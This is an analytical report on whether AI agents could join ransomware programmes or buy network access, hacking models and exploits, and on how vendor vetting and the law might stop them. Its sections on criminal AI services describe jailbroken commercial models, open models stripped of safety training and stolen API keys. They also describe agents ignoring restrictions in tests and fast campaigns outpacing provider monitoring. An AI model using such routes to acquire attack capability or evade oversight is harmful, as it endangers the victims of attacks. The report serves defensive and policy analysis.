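In a typical attack, the affiliate buys access to the victim's network from an initial access broker or breaks in without one. It then explores the network, steals data, locks the computers and negotiates with the victim. The operator supplies the ransomware, a site for the negotiations and another for publishing the data of victims who refuse to pay.

Ransomware operators provide their affiliates with a good deal of administrative software. The FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) describes the BlackCat group's control panel. For each victim, the panel showed the affiliate the ransom demanded, a discounted price, the deadline and the chat with the victim.

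Three American security professionals became BlackCat affiliates in 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, they extorted about $1.2 million in bitcoin from one victim. The administrators took 20%, about $240,000, and the three men split the remaining $960,000, leaving each with about $320,000 before laundering costs. Buying access to the victim's network at $6,400, the average asking price on one forum in late 2025, would have cost less than 1% of their combined share.

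LockBit, at times the most active ransomware group in the world, charged the same 20%. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) traced ransoms on the Bitcoin blockchain and found that the operator received 19–20% in all 16 cases where its share was traceable.

Access brokers sometimes take a share of the ransom too, as Aleksei Volkov did, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. A broker paid this way has to care whether the buyer is competent and honest.

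### How operators have screened affiliates

According to an affidavit, an FBI informant answered an advertisement for affiliates of the BlackCat ransomware group. A member of the group asked questions to gauge the informant's skill at breaking into networks, liked the answers, and provided a login for the group's affiliate panel. The FBI later obtained the keys to 946 of the group's hidden sites and offered a decryption tool to more than 400 victims. The affidavit doesn't state whether the informant's access led to the keys. The case shows that someone working for the police can pass a skill test. A capable AI agent probably could too, since technical knowledge is one of its main strengths.

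Searchlight Cyber's *LockBit in its Own Words* (2025) reports that LockBit's standard programme normally required a deposit of one bitcoin, worth about $92,000 at the average early-2025 rate used in Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak*. LockBit also considered an applicant's reputation, team, wallet balance and record with other ransomware programmes. A new AI agent might have the money but would have no such record, unless it worked for a criminal and could rely on theirs.

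Some Russian-speaking groups have preferred applicants who speak Russian, partly because a foreign police officer may struggle to pass as a Russian speaker. Language models write good Russian, so this is a weak check on an AI agent. Nationality has not always mattered. BlackCat either knew that its three American affiliates were American when it accepted them or never found out.

Operators also worry about police at home. An operator living in Russia may be able to ignore an American indictment for years, but a careless affiliate could prompt a Russian investigation. LockBit, like most such programmes, forbids attacks on Russian organisations, but in early 2025 attackers using two affiliate accounts hit a Moscow bridge-building department and the town of Chebarkul. LockBit blamed rivals or the FBI and offered both victims free decryption. The decryption failed, and Chebarkul's administration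 threatened to go to the federal authorities.

### LockBit's cheap entry

On 7 May 2025, someone broke into LockBit's site and published a database covering 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. The database came from a "Lite" panel that anyone could join by paying $777. LockBit's leader said in an interview that a newcomer could start work within five minutes. The fee was partly a defence against researchers, whom the leader wanted to charge for looking around.

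The database confirms that LockBit admitted beginners. Castaño and colleagues found 75 user accounts, of which LockBit had tagged 62 as "newbie", only five as "verified", four as "pentester" (someone who tests security by breaking in) and one as "scammer".

The offer attracted few paying customers. Trellix found that LockBit had created 2,338 bitcoin wallets to collect the fee, but only 12 had received it, for a total of about $9,300. LockBit had boasted of $100,000 a month. Another 1,335 wallets were for Monero, which is much harder to trace, so some payments may be missing. Vojtáš (2025), in *Ransomware Inc. The Business Model Behind LockBit's Millions*, counted 40 active affiliates. Ten had joined by paying the fee, and only ten of the 40 made any money.

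LockBit restricted newcomers instead of investigating them. Searchlight Cyber found that Lite affiliates did not hold the keys to unlock victims' files and had to wait, sometimes for days, for "the boss" or "tech support" to provide them. This also protects the operator's income, because the ransom goes to the affiliate's own wallet and the operator can withhold the keys until its 20% arrives.

Trellix thinks the Lite panel differed from the full one only in having open registration, because verified affiliates also used Lite and received similar payouts. The full panel's database did not leak, so nobody outside LockBit can properly compare the two. Messages in which affiliates tell victims to wait for the boss are good evidence of what Lite affiliates could not do themselves.

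For more than four months, an AI agent with $777 in cryptocurrency could have applied to LockBit without references or a history. Police had seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, its revenue had fallen by almost 80%, and it was so short of experienced affiliates that it advertised the programme to its own victims. Other operators may have been stricter, since a group with plenty of applicants can be choosier. Police pressure may therefore make operators more suspicious of strangers but leave the worst-hit ones too desperate to turn them away.

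LockBit still offered cheap affiliate access after the leak. SonicWall found that LockBit's affiliate portal had added compulsory registration and a CAPTCHA, and that the fee was now $500. Only the CAPTCHA is aimed at software, and LockBit probably added it to stop automated attacks on the site.

### What access costs

Access sellers often know even less about their customers. The Record's *Jordanian initial access broker pleads guilty to helping target 50 companies* describes Feras Albashiti, who sold access to 50 companies' networks for $5,000. The buyer was an undercover FBI agent who had first contacted him in May 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice dates the sale to 19 May, so Albashiti, an established seller with a good reputation, had known his customer for less than three weeks. Four months later, the FBI paid him $15,000 for a program that disables security software.

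Estimates of the usual price of access to a victim vary widely. The Record reports that the security company Darkweb IQ found the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026 because of an oversupply. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) seems to show the opposite, with average asking prices rising about fortyfold in a year. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026) puts most offers in the low thousands of dollars.

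| Goods | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One infostealer log, with a single computer's saved passwords and cookies | $5–50 | SOCRadar, 2026 |
| Access to a company | $439 on average | Darkweb IQ, 2026, in The Record |
| Access to a company, three forums | $2,726 on average | Rapid7, second half of 2024 |
| Access to a company, RAMP only | About $6,400 on average | Rapid7, second half of 2025 |
| Access to a company, five forums | $113,275 on average | Rapid7, second half of 2025 |
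| Zero-day exploit | $100 to over $150,000 | SOCRadar, 2026 |

The $113,275 average is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay. Rapid7 added two forums to its study in 2025, and one of them had far higher prices than the rest. If Rapid7 counted each of the 530 adverts equally, and the three smallest forums charged about as much as RAMP, the average on the expensive forum must have been around $260,000. Yet Rapid7 describes the access sold there as low- to mid-tier. A few unrealistically high asking prices could explain this. Even the 2024 average was higher than most buyers needed to pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that 39% of that year's offers cost $500 to $1,000.

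An AI agent risks less money buying access than buying a zero-day. If a login turns out to be fake, the agent loses hundreds of dollars rather than $80,000, so it can afford to be cheated several times. Offers of access are also fairly standard, which makes them much easier to compare than exploits for different products. Three kinds of remote access accounted for 45% of the offers Rapid7 studied, and adverts usually state whether the account belongs to an ordinary user or an administrator.

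An agent can also quickly find out whether a login works, though trying it may alert the company. SOCRadar says that a log less than 48 hours old can cost several times as much as an older one, because its passwords and cookies still work. An agent that can buy and use a login within minutes loses less of that value than a person who takes days.

The LockBit database gives a rough idea of whether buying access is profitable. Vojtáš counted 246 victims, of whom 19 paid a total of 24.8 bitcoin. At $92,000 per bitcoin, the affiliates' 80% share averages about $7,400 across all 246 victims. But one company paid 21.1 of those bitcoin. Without it, the average is about $1,100, which would leave a profit of about $660 on access bought for $439 and a loss on access bought for $2,726.

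Few skilled criminals would spend days on an attack for an average of $660, but AI agents with low enough computing costs could make small companies worth attacking, even if attackers never found another victim willing to pay $2 million. The AI used in the shopping-site campaign cost about $4 per target, although a full ransomware attack takes much more work.

### How far ransomware groups had automated their work

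By late 2026, criminals were using AI agents for large parts of ransomware attacks. In the best-documented case, a person still made the important decisions.

IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reports what the security company CloudSEK found on a server that an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group had left open to the internet. The affiliate used OpenCode, a free AI coding agent, to research targets and build tools. Each session ended with handover files to paste into the next session, which listed the target, the access already gained and the rules. The human operator chose the targets and approved sensitive steps, and one rule barred the agent from testing stolen logins without permission.

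The affiliate scanned hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for a flaw in the office software Confluence, with no confirmed success. The affiliate's successful attacks used leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw in Metabase, a data analysis program. This is one criminal's record, but it fits the argument that an agent would do better to buy a login than a zero-day.

The group behind the Aur0ra ransomware handed more of the work to AI agents. The security company Sophos found that the group gave agents stolen logins and let them move through victims' networks towards administrator control (Markovic, 2026, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*). *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) had reported in August that operators of "Aurora", apparently the same ransomware, were using a commercial coding agent.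 When the 3AM group attacked European schools, Bitdefender's investigators saw signs of a person at the keyboard in some parts of the attack and an AI agent working in a loop in others (Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*).

In July, researchers reported a ransomware campaign, JadePuffer, that they called the first to be fully agentic (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*). "Fully agentic" describes how an attack runs. A person can still choose the aim, start the agent and collect the money, so the label is not evidence that an agent took up extortion on its own.

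Broader statistics obscure this distinction. The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* could include attacks in which a criminal only used a chatbot to polish an email.

LeMagIT's *Ransomware & IA* (2026) reports that extortionists also use AI after a break-in, to get more value from stolen data. LockBit's affiliates were already quoting victims' insurance policies and bank balances to them in 2025, and an agent can search a company's files for such documents much faster than a person can.

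### Whether an operator would object to an agent

A ransomware operator who takes 20% of each ransom has little reason to care whether a person or an AI agent earned it. Three-quarters of LockBit's active affiliates made nothing, so an agent that successfully extorted one small company would have earned more than most of them. In Hudson Rock's hypothetical story, an agent installs ransomware from an unspecified source, and a programme like LockBit Lite is a plausible one.

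A cautious operator would still have reasons to refuse an agent. If the agent runs on a commercial AI model, the model's supplier may notice the attack and report it to the police. The agent might also attack a forbidden target, since agents have ignored restrictions in tests. An operator in Russia, for example, would not want an agent to attack a Russian town's computers.

Negotiation is another weak point for AI agents. Anthropic's employees talked an earlier Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and a professional ransom negotiator would try much harder. Human criminals make concessions too, and LockBit's affiliates commonly gave discounts of 10–80%.

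Operators also fear that someone who is arrested might inform on them in return for a shorter sentence. An AI agent doesn't have that incentive, but anyone who seizes its files may recover all the information it held, as CloudSEK did from the Rhysida affiliate's server.

Money may be an operator's strongest reason to turn an agent away. If agents can replace affiliates, the operator can run its own agents and keep the whole ransom. On the $1.2 million that the three Americans extorted, the operator would have made another $960,000, less the cost of access and computing. Groups don't seem to have replaced their affiliates so far. ScanNetSecurity's *中核メンバーわずか 9 人、AI とアフィリエイト活用で数カ月でトップクラスのランサムウェア犯罪組織に* (2026) reports Check Point's finding that a group with only nine core members became a top-tier ransomware group within months by using both AI and affiliates.

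An operator can refuse an AI agent only if it knows the customer is one, and a criminal's agent can go unnoticed by using the criminal's own account. An agent that works for no one would fail a serious background check, but LockBit Lite did not run one. An honest security firm's agent has no use for ransomware, though it might buy a stolen login to get into the client network it is testing. A seller like Albashiti, who sold to an FBI agent within three weeks, would be unlikely to find out that the buyer was an AI agent.

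### Evidence that would settle it

No ransomware operator is publicly known to have accepted an AI agent as an affiliate. LockBit didn't tag any user in its database as an AI, but the database ends in April 2025, when agents were much weaker, and LockBit may not have noticed if a user was an AI.

Seized records could prove that an agent had joined a ransomware service by itself if investigators had them from both sides of the deal. An operator's database can show when an account logged in, what it wrote and which wallet paid its fee. Activity at all hours would be suspicious but inconclusive, because a team working in shifts looks the same. Messages written by a model would also be inconclusive, because a person can paste them in. The agent's own files would be better evidence. The Rhysida affiliate's files recorded a person's orders and the steps that needed approval. If investigators found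 a server whose files contained no such orders, and matched its wallet to a fee in an operator's database, they would have a strong case that the agent had joined by itself. They would still have to rule out that a person had set it up and told it to extort money.

Undercover work could answer the question sooner. An informant inside a programme could ask the operator what it thinks of AI affiliates. With a court's permission, police could also submit several applications from both people and an AI agent, then withdraw before any attack. The agent should disclose that it is an AI in half of its applications. If operators accepted it only when it did not disclose this, that would mean they object to agents but cannot recognise them. If they accepted it either way, they would have no wish to keep agents out, so better screening would not help.

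## Paying for AI models that can hack

Access to a capable AI model is probably the easiest hacking capability for an AI agent to buy in 2026. Millions of ordinary customers buy it, prices start at a few dollars, and it's available within seconds. Most AI companies also sell access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. API requests usually come from software, so one from an agent doesn't look odd.

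Fraud is a small risk too. An agent can ask a few test questions and judge the answers before it spends more, and a worthless subscription might cost it only $8.

An agent that already runs on one model might pay for another that is better at finding flaws, or that accepts requests its own model refuses. It might also do this for privacy. If a security firm's agent sends part of its work to an outside model, the firm's records of the agent's reasoning will not include that part.

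Paying for model time does not guarantee access to any particular network, and an agent can use a lot of it on attempts that fail. An agent trying to enter one company immediately may do better to buy a stolen login. AI companies also restrict access to the models that are best at hacking.

### Criminal subscriptions

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* describes AI services that the security company found on criminal forums in the first half of 2026. One gives 50 free answers without registration and then charges from $8 a month. It takes only cryptocurrency and does not check identities. Its operator claims to have trained the model from scratch without any safety rules, but Trellix could not verify this.

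Another service costs $100 a month. The seller warns customers in its advert not to expect finished malware from one request, because serious work takes skill with AI. To demonstrate the service, the seller published an exploit for a file-compression program. The flaw had been known since July 2025 and other attackers had already used it, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the service can find new flaws.

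A possibly related seller offered a program that customers run on their own computers. According to the advert, a customer types in a company's web address and gets a full plan for installing ransomware on its systems, with the commands for each step. Trellix couldn't confirm that it works reliably either. If it does, nobody can cut off a customer who misuses it, because there is no account to close.

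Many of these services may be selling very little. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that most are built on somebody else's model, either a commercial one with instructions meant to get round its safety rules or an open one with a new name. Some are scams. ReliaQuest, another security company, also sees criminals putting less effort into building their own models and more into manipulating mainstream ones.

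Customers also have to trust the operator to keep their information secret. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that hackers broke into one well-known criminal chatbot in 2026 and exposed the email addresses and payment data of about 19,000 users. Such a leak could damage the reputation of an agent's principal, even though the agent has no reputation of its own to lose.

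### Stolen and resold access

Criminals can get better models by using someone else's account. They steal login cookies or API keys. An API key is a long password that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) examines a collection of stolen data that appeared on the messaging app Telegram in August. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of valid login tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against stolen logins, but the victims' bills are hard to dismiss. One software architect was charged $25,000 for AI use he had not authorised, and one organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million.

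September's attacks on shopping sites used about $5,000 worth of AI. At that price, the architect's $25,000 would pay for five such campaigns, and $1 million would pay for 200.

Instead of stealing from customers, some resellers open large numbers of fake accounts, collect the free credits that cloud companies give to new users, and sell access to the pooled credits. Kirk found one that relied on $100 credits and had nearly 900 active users. If each user used $50 of AI a month, the reseller would need 450 new accounts every month. Automated sign-ups happen on that scale. Okta recorded more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month, all from 251 internet addresses, at a company that offered free trials of AI video.

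| What is for sale | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal chatbot | From $8 a month | Trellix |
| Criminal AI service for hacking and programming | $100 a month | Trellix |
| Stolen login cookie for a Claude subscription | $0.50–35, paid by a dealer who buys in bulk | Trellix |
| API access through a reseller | 65% below official prices | Trellix |
| Resold access to AI services | Sometimes 70–90% below subscription prices | Kirk |
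| GLM, an open model, through a reseller | $0.053 per million input tokens (pieces of text), against $1.12 officially | Pogorelec |

The discounts matter mainly for expensive jobs. Anyday Security's median exploit cost $25.42 to build with a GLM model. If the reseller's 95% discount applied to the whole bill, it would save about $24, and few criminals would go to much trouble for that. XBOW spent $40,000 on its Chrome chain, so a discount of 70–90% would save $28,000 to $36,000.

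Attackers can also use stolen keys to make the keys' owners pay for attacks. Pogorelec reports research by the security company Bitsight, which followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. One seller offered a hacking tool that did not include an AI model, so the customer supplies stolen keys, along with a spending limit and a list of targets. The seller claimed that the tool had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

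*An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a ten-day campaign whose victims paid most of its cost.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It attributed the falling cost of these attacks to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is the best evidence that attackers use what these markets sell, because the NCSC hears from organisations that have been attacked and has no product to advertise.

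The NCSC also said that the agents exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. On this evidence, an agent paying for model time mostly gets speed and persistence. If it needed to get into a well-defended company without being detected, it would still have reason to buy other hacking capability.

Not all the buyers want to hack, either. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use such services to reach American models they can't access directly, and many other customers may just want cheap help with programming. Sophos found some forum members selling API keys and others asking for help with basic setup. That lack of skill limits many human buyers, but an agent that already runs on a good model should have no trouble connecting to another.

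### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. An agent can use such a model without a seller if it has a powerful enough computer, which it can rent. The company that rents out the computer may check the customer's identity but does not normally read the output of the customer's model.

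Users can also remove a downloaded model's safety training. Bitsight found members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums doing this and ranking models by how readily they follow instructions. Mentions of open-weight models on the forums rose sharply during the study. Flashpoint, which also monitors criminal forums, says that criminals now have the skill to run such models privately and no longer need to buy access in public. If so, the forums will show less of what criminals do with AI.

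The main dispute is over how far these models lag behind the restricted ones. Uren (2026), writing in a cybersecurity newsletter in June, argued that open-weight models had already closed the gap and made the debate about restricting Anthropic's Mythos models moot. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a more cautious view from AISI, which said that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. This implies that they did not have them yet.

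*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that automated break-in tests needed the best commercial models until recently, but that newer research gets competitive results from small models on local machines. It also cites AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Both could be right about different tasks. A model can be good enough to break into an unpatched shopping site long before it can complete 32 steps in a row. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish about 19% of such attacks (0.95³²). At 99%, it will finish about 72%.

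By December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest commercial ones. An agent that can wait that long may therefore not need to get past a company's checks.

### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Fortune (2026) reported that the programme included roughly 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, in addition to its launch partners.

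Project Glasswing then grew from about 50 members to about 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). By then, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. New members must meet Anthropic's security criteria. When it announced the expansion, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

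Customers outside the programme can use Anthropic's general models to review code and repair known flaws, but safeguards may block requests to test an exploit or break into a system, even if the owner has given permission. Security professionals who need to do such testing can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. According to Anthropic, organisations that use its API or enterprise plan can apply for any level. Customers on personal and team plans, and independent researchers and bug hunters who apply as individuals, can get only the level for defence.

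Anthropic asks applicants for details about themselves and their organisation, a description of their security work, and a signed statement about their controls. An earlier version of the rules, from July, also required customers to let Anthropic keep their data. Businesses that pay for a service that stores no data had to set up a separate workspace to join. Without stored records, Anthropic would have trouble investigating a complaint about a customer's past activity.

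OpenAI describes its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as based on identity and trust. Approved customers get fewer refusals, but they do not automatically get GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive and gives to a smaller group under stricter checks and monitoring. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on extra account security, and that organisations can instead state that their staff use phishing-resistant logins.

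OpenAI assesses applicants to Daybreak, a related programme, by considering their identity, the risks, the intended use, and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An administrator then turns on access for particular users or projects. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to help protect civilian infrastructure.

The American government has sometimes decided which customers can use these models. In June 2026, OpenAI limited a new model called Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The same month, Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after releasing them, because an order barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had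 reviewed an analysis of Fable, said the analysis showed no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

OpenAI's restriction did not last long. By August, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the same model, to the public.

### What a model provider can do that a broker cannot

On paper, these checks resemble those of a careful exploit broker, but they may be less thorough. A broker may know its few customers personally, while an AI company with thousands of applicants will have to rely mostly on documents and on what applicants say about themselves.

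A broker loses control of an exploit when it hands over the code, whereas a model provider keeps the model on its own computers and sells only access to it. The provider can close an account within minutes and, if it keeps records, read customers' requests. It can also forbid customers from sharing access and look for signs that they are doing so. OpenAI does not let customers extend trusted access to their own clients or build it into products for outsiders, while the broker Netragard had to rely on Hacking Team's own account of its customers.

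If a provider closes an agent's account, the agent keeps anything it has already made with the model, such as a firewall exploit. Attackers who work quickly are therefore much harder to stop in time. If a provider had a 10% chance of noticing an attacker on any given day, it would catch about 65% of ten-day campaigns before they ended (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but only 10% of one-day campaigns.

Some attackers have kept their access for much longer than ten days. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found several criminal operations that had relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, for weeks. Monitoring may have improved since then, and Check Point could not have counted attackers who gave up after an early ban.

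A provider monitoring how its model is used has to distinguish attacks from authorised tests, which can involve identical requests. Anthropic studied misuse of its models and found that the techniques people asked for set the most dangerous users apart. It expects this signal to become less useful, because more users will ask for the same techniques and the most dangerous will differ mainly in the software they build around the model. A provider could get better evidence by asking customers to prove that they control a target, as a bounty platform can with a website.

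These checks were not designed to keep out agents. An honest security firm's agent would probably have approved access from the start, because the firm would have switched it on for the agent's project. The provider's best chance of stopping it would be to notice that it was attacking a system outside the firm's contract. A criminal's agent could apply through a straw company or avoid the checks by using an open model. An agent with no principal would struggle to pass an identity check, but it could pay $8 in cryptocurrency for a service that doesn't require one.

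Criminals can also get round the checks by stealing access. A stolen login cookie can let them into an account even if its login method resists phishing. It is unclear whether criminals have obtained the restricted models this way. Trellix reports that a forum was reselling access to Claude Mythos, but the caption on Trellix's screenshot refers to Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public.

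Providers can cancel stolen keys once they know about them. In October, OpenCode, which makes the coding agent that the Rhysida affiliate used, said a break-in might have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of its users, and notices to revoke the keys followed, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Cancelling keys works well after a known breach, but less well against someone who has keys from many victims and can switch to another when one stops working.

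An agent may not need a key either, since it could hijack exposed AI models, as the malicious agent that Fadilpašić described did.

### Measuring whether the checks reduce harm

AI companies publish reports about the misuse they stop, but each company sees only how its own models are used. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. A fall in misuse at one company could therefore mean that its checks work or that attackers have gone elsewhere.

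Following attackers after a ban would help to separate the two. A provider could tell investigators which servers a banned customer had attacked from, and the investigators could check whether attacks from those servers stopped, slowed or continued with another model. If 80 of 100 banned attackers were working at the same pace a week later, the bans would have stopped or slowed at most 20. The study should include customers whom the provider refused at the application stage, though most of them will be honest people with poor paperwork.

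When the evidence allows, investigators could also record what kind of model an attacker used and whether the attacker used an approved, ordinary or stolen account or ran an open model. If approved accounts almost never appear, either vetting is working or few attackers bother to apply. Test applications from fake firms would help show which explanation is right.

The value of restricting a model also depends on what defenders do before open models catch up. Researchers could test a restricted model at release, and each new open model afterwards, on the same set of attacks and count the months until an open model matches it. If that takes six months, the makers of the affected software would have to fix about 55 flaws a day to get through the 10,000 that Project Glasswing's partners had found by the summer. Any agent that can download a model and rent a computer would then be able to exploit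 the flaws that remained.

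## Whether law can reach a non-human buyer

No court can imprison an AI agent, and no major legal system treats one as a person with duties of its own. Laws on hacking tools therefore apply to an agent's purchase only through someone else, such as the seller, the agent's principal or a company that handles the money. Some of these laws apply to any forbidden deal, but others apply only if someone meant harm, which may not be the case when the buyer is an agent.

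### Export controls

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of such goods, and each country then writes the lists into its own law. The members include the United States, Russia and most of the European Union, but not China or the United Arab Emirates.

In December 2013, the members added entries on "intrusion software". The term means software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The entries cover the systems that create, control or deliver intrusion software, and the technology (in effect, the know-how) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A spyware vendor therefore needs a licence to export the server that controls infected phones. Someone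 who exports only a finished exploit may not need one, although a written explanation of how it works could count as technology.

Security researchers objected that they share this know-how to get flaws fixed. A German researcher who emails an American software maker a full account of a new exploit is exporting technology. In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required licences for many such exchanges, then dropped them after hundreds of mostly critical comments. The same year, HP, which then ran the Zero Day Initiative, pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because moving exploits across borders was legally difficult.

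Wassenaar's members responded in December 2017 by exempting technology exchanged to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack. The American rule of October 2021 went further by letting companies export these items to most customers in most countries without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries or many government buyers in countries that the US government distrusts. It also doesn't cover an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

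The European Union's dual-use regulation, also from 2021, contains the Wassenaar entries and adds a rule for surveillance tools that are not on its control list. An exporter needs a licence for these tools if the authorities warn it that they may be intended for repression or serious human rights abuses. If the exporter's own checks suggest such a use, it must tell the authorities.

These rules bind the seller, so they formally apply whether a person or an agent placed the order. But they depend on the end user, the destination and the purpose, and an agent can obscure all three. Suppose an American broker sells an exploit delivery system to an agent on a rented server in Ohio. If a criminal in Minsk directs the agent, the software may leave the country within seconds, though the broker thinks it has made a domestic sale. If the agent stays in Ohio and attacks a company in Texas, the software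 never leaves the country. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but an agent with no principal has no nationality to check.

The easiest improvement would be to clarify what gives an exporter "reason to know." The Commerce Department already publishes a list of warning signs for exporters, such as a customer's reluctance to say what a product is for. It could add a customer's inability to produce a responsible person to confirm the order. An exporter that ignored this sign would have difficulty claiming ignorance later, and the change would require only new guidance, not another round of negotiations among 42 countries.

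### Criminal law and whose intent counts

The Council of Europe opened the main treaty on computer crime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Article 6 requires members to make it a crime to produce, sell or procure programs designed mainly for computer crime, or passwords that give access to a system. The person must act intentionally and without right, with the aim that somebody will use the item to commit such a crime. The article exempts authorised testing.

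Members can opt out of most of Article 6, but not its ban on selling and distributing passwords. A country can therefore join the treaty and leave the purchase of an exploit legal. Russia and China have not joined.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act has separate tests for buyers and sellers. Under section 3A, a buyer commits an offence by obtaining a program or data with the intention of using it for a computer crime, or in order to pass it on for such use. A seller commits one by supplying or offering it while believing that somebody is likely to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years. A forum seller who offers a firewall exploit to anyone is therefore probably guilty whether the buyer is a gang, a police officer or an AI agent, because the seller's offence depends only on what the seller believes.

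To convict a buyer, prosecutors must find a person who had criminal intent. This is easiest when the agent works for a criminal, because the law can treat it like any other tool. The criminal's instructions to the agent may be better evidence than a conversation between two people. The Rhysida affiliate, for example, left a server full of files that listed targets and rules for the agent.

The law is harder to apply when the instruction is vague. Suppose someone tells an agent to make as much money as it can, and the agent buys an exploit and robs a company. English juries may infer that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew that, but few people can be virtually certain what an agent will buy. Being careless about the possibility that it will buy an exploit isn't enough under section 3A.

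The honest security firm has an even better defence, since nobody there wanted the purchase. A company's guilt normally depends on what someone senior knew or intended. The Budapest treaty also requires members to hold companies liable for poor supervision, but only if the lapse allowed a "natural person" under the company's authority to commit a crime for the company's benefit. An agent is not a natural person, so a firm could give one a large budget, fail to watch it, and commit no crime when it bought an exploit. That would change if an employee discovered the purchase and decided to keep the exploit for an attack the client had not authorised.

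If the agent has no principal, there may be no guilty buyer. A seller who knew this might argue that the exploit could not be used "to commit an offence", because software can't commit one. The argument is untested, and courts would probably look for a way round it, perhaps by treating the seller as having carried out the attack through an innocent intermediary.

Parliament could close part of this gap without deciding whether an agent has intentions. Since September 2025, Britain has held large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud by their employees and other associates, unless they had reasonable procedures to stop it. A similar offence could cover companies whose AI agents buy hacking tools. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the purchase happened and that the company had taken no reasonable steps to prevent it. The offence would have to exempt purchases for authorised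 testing, so that it doesn't punish the firms that most need to study exploits.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

There is no known prosecution over a sale to an AI agent. The best recent example of legal action against the exploit trade involves only people.

Peter Williams, an Australian general manager at an American defence contractor, sold eight stolen exploits to the Russian broker Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. The contractor was probably Trenchant, a division of L3Harris, according to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The company had meant to sell the exploits only to the American government and selected allies. Williams delivered them through encrypted channels. But he also signed several written contracts, which provided for a payment at the time of sale and further payments for support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former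 General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026).

The State Department says Operation Zero paid $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. The US Attorney whose office prosecuted Williams said "up to $4 million", which may include money that the contracts promised but the broker never paid. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times the State Department's figure.

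Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervision afterward, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. The charges depended on the exploits belonging to someone else. A freelancer who wrote eight exploits and sold them to the same broker would have stolen nothing, so prosecutors would have needed a different law.

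The American government sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and several associates on the same day, including a suspected member of the Trickbot hacking group. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the State Department's sanctions were the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against the theft of trade secrets.

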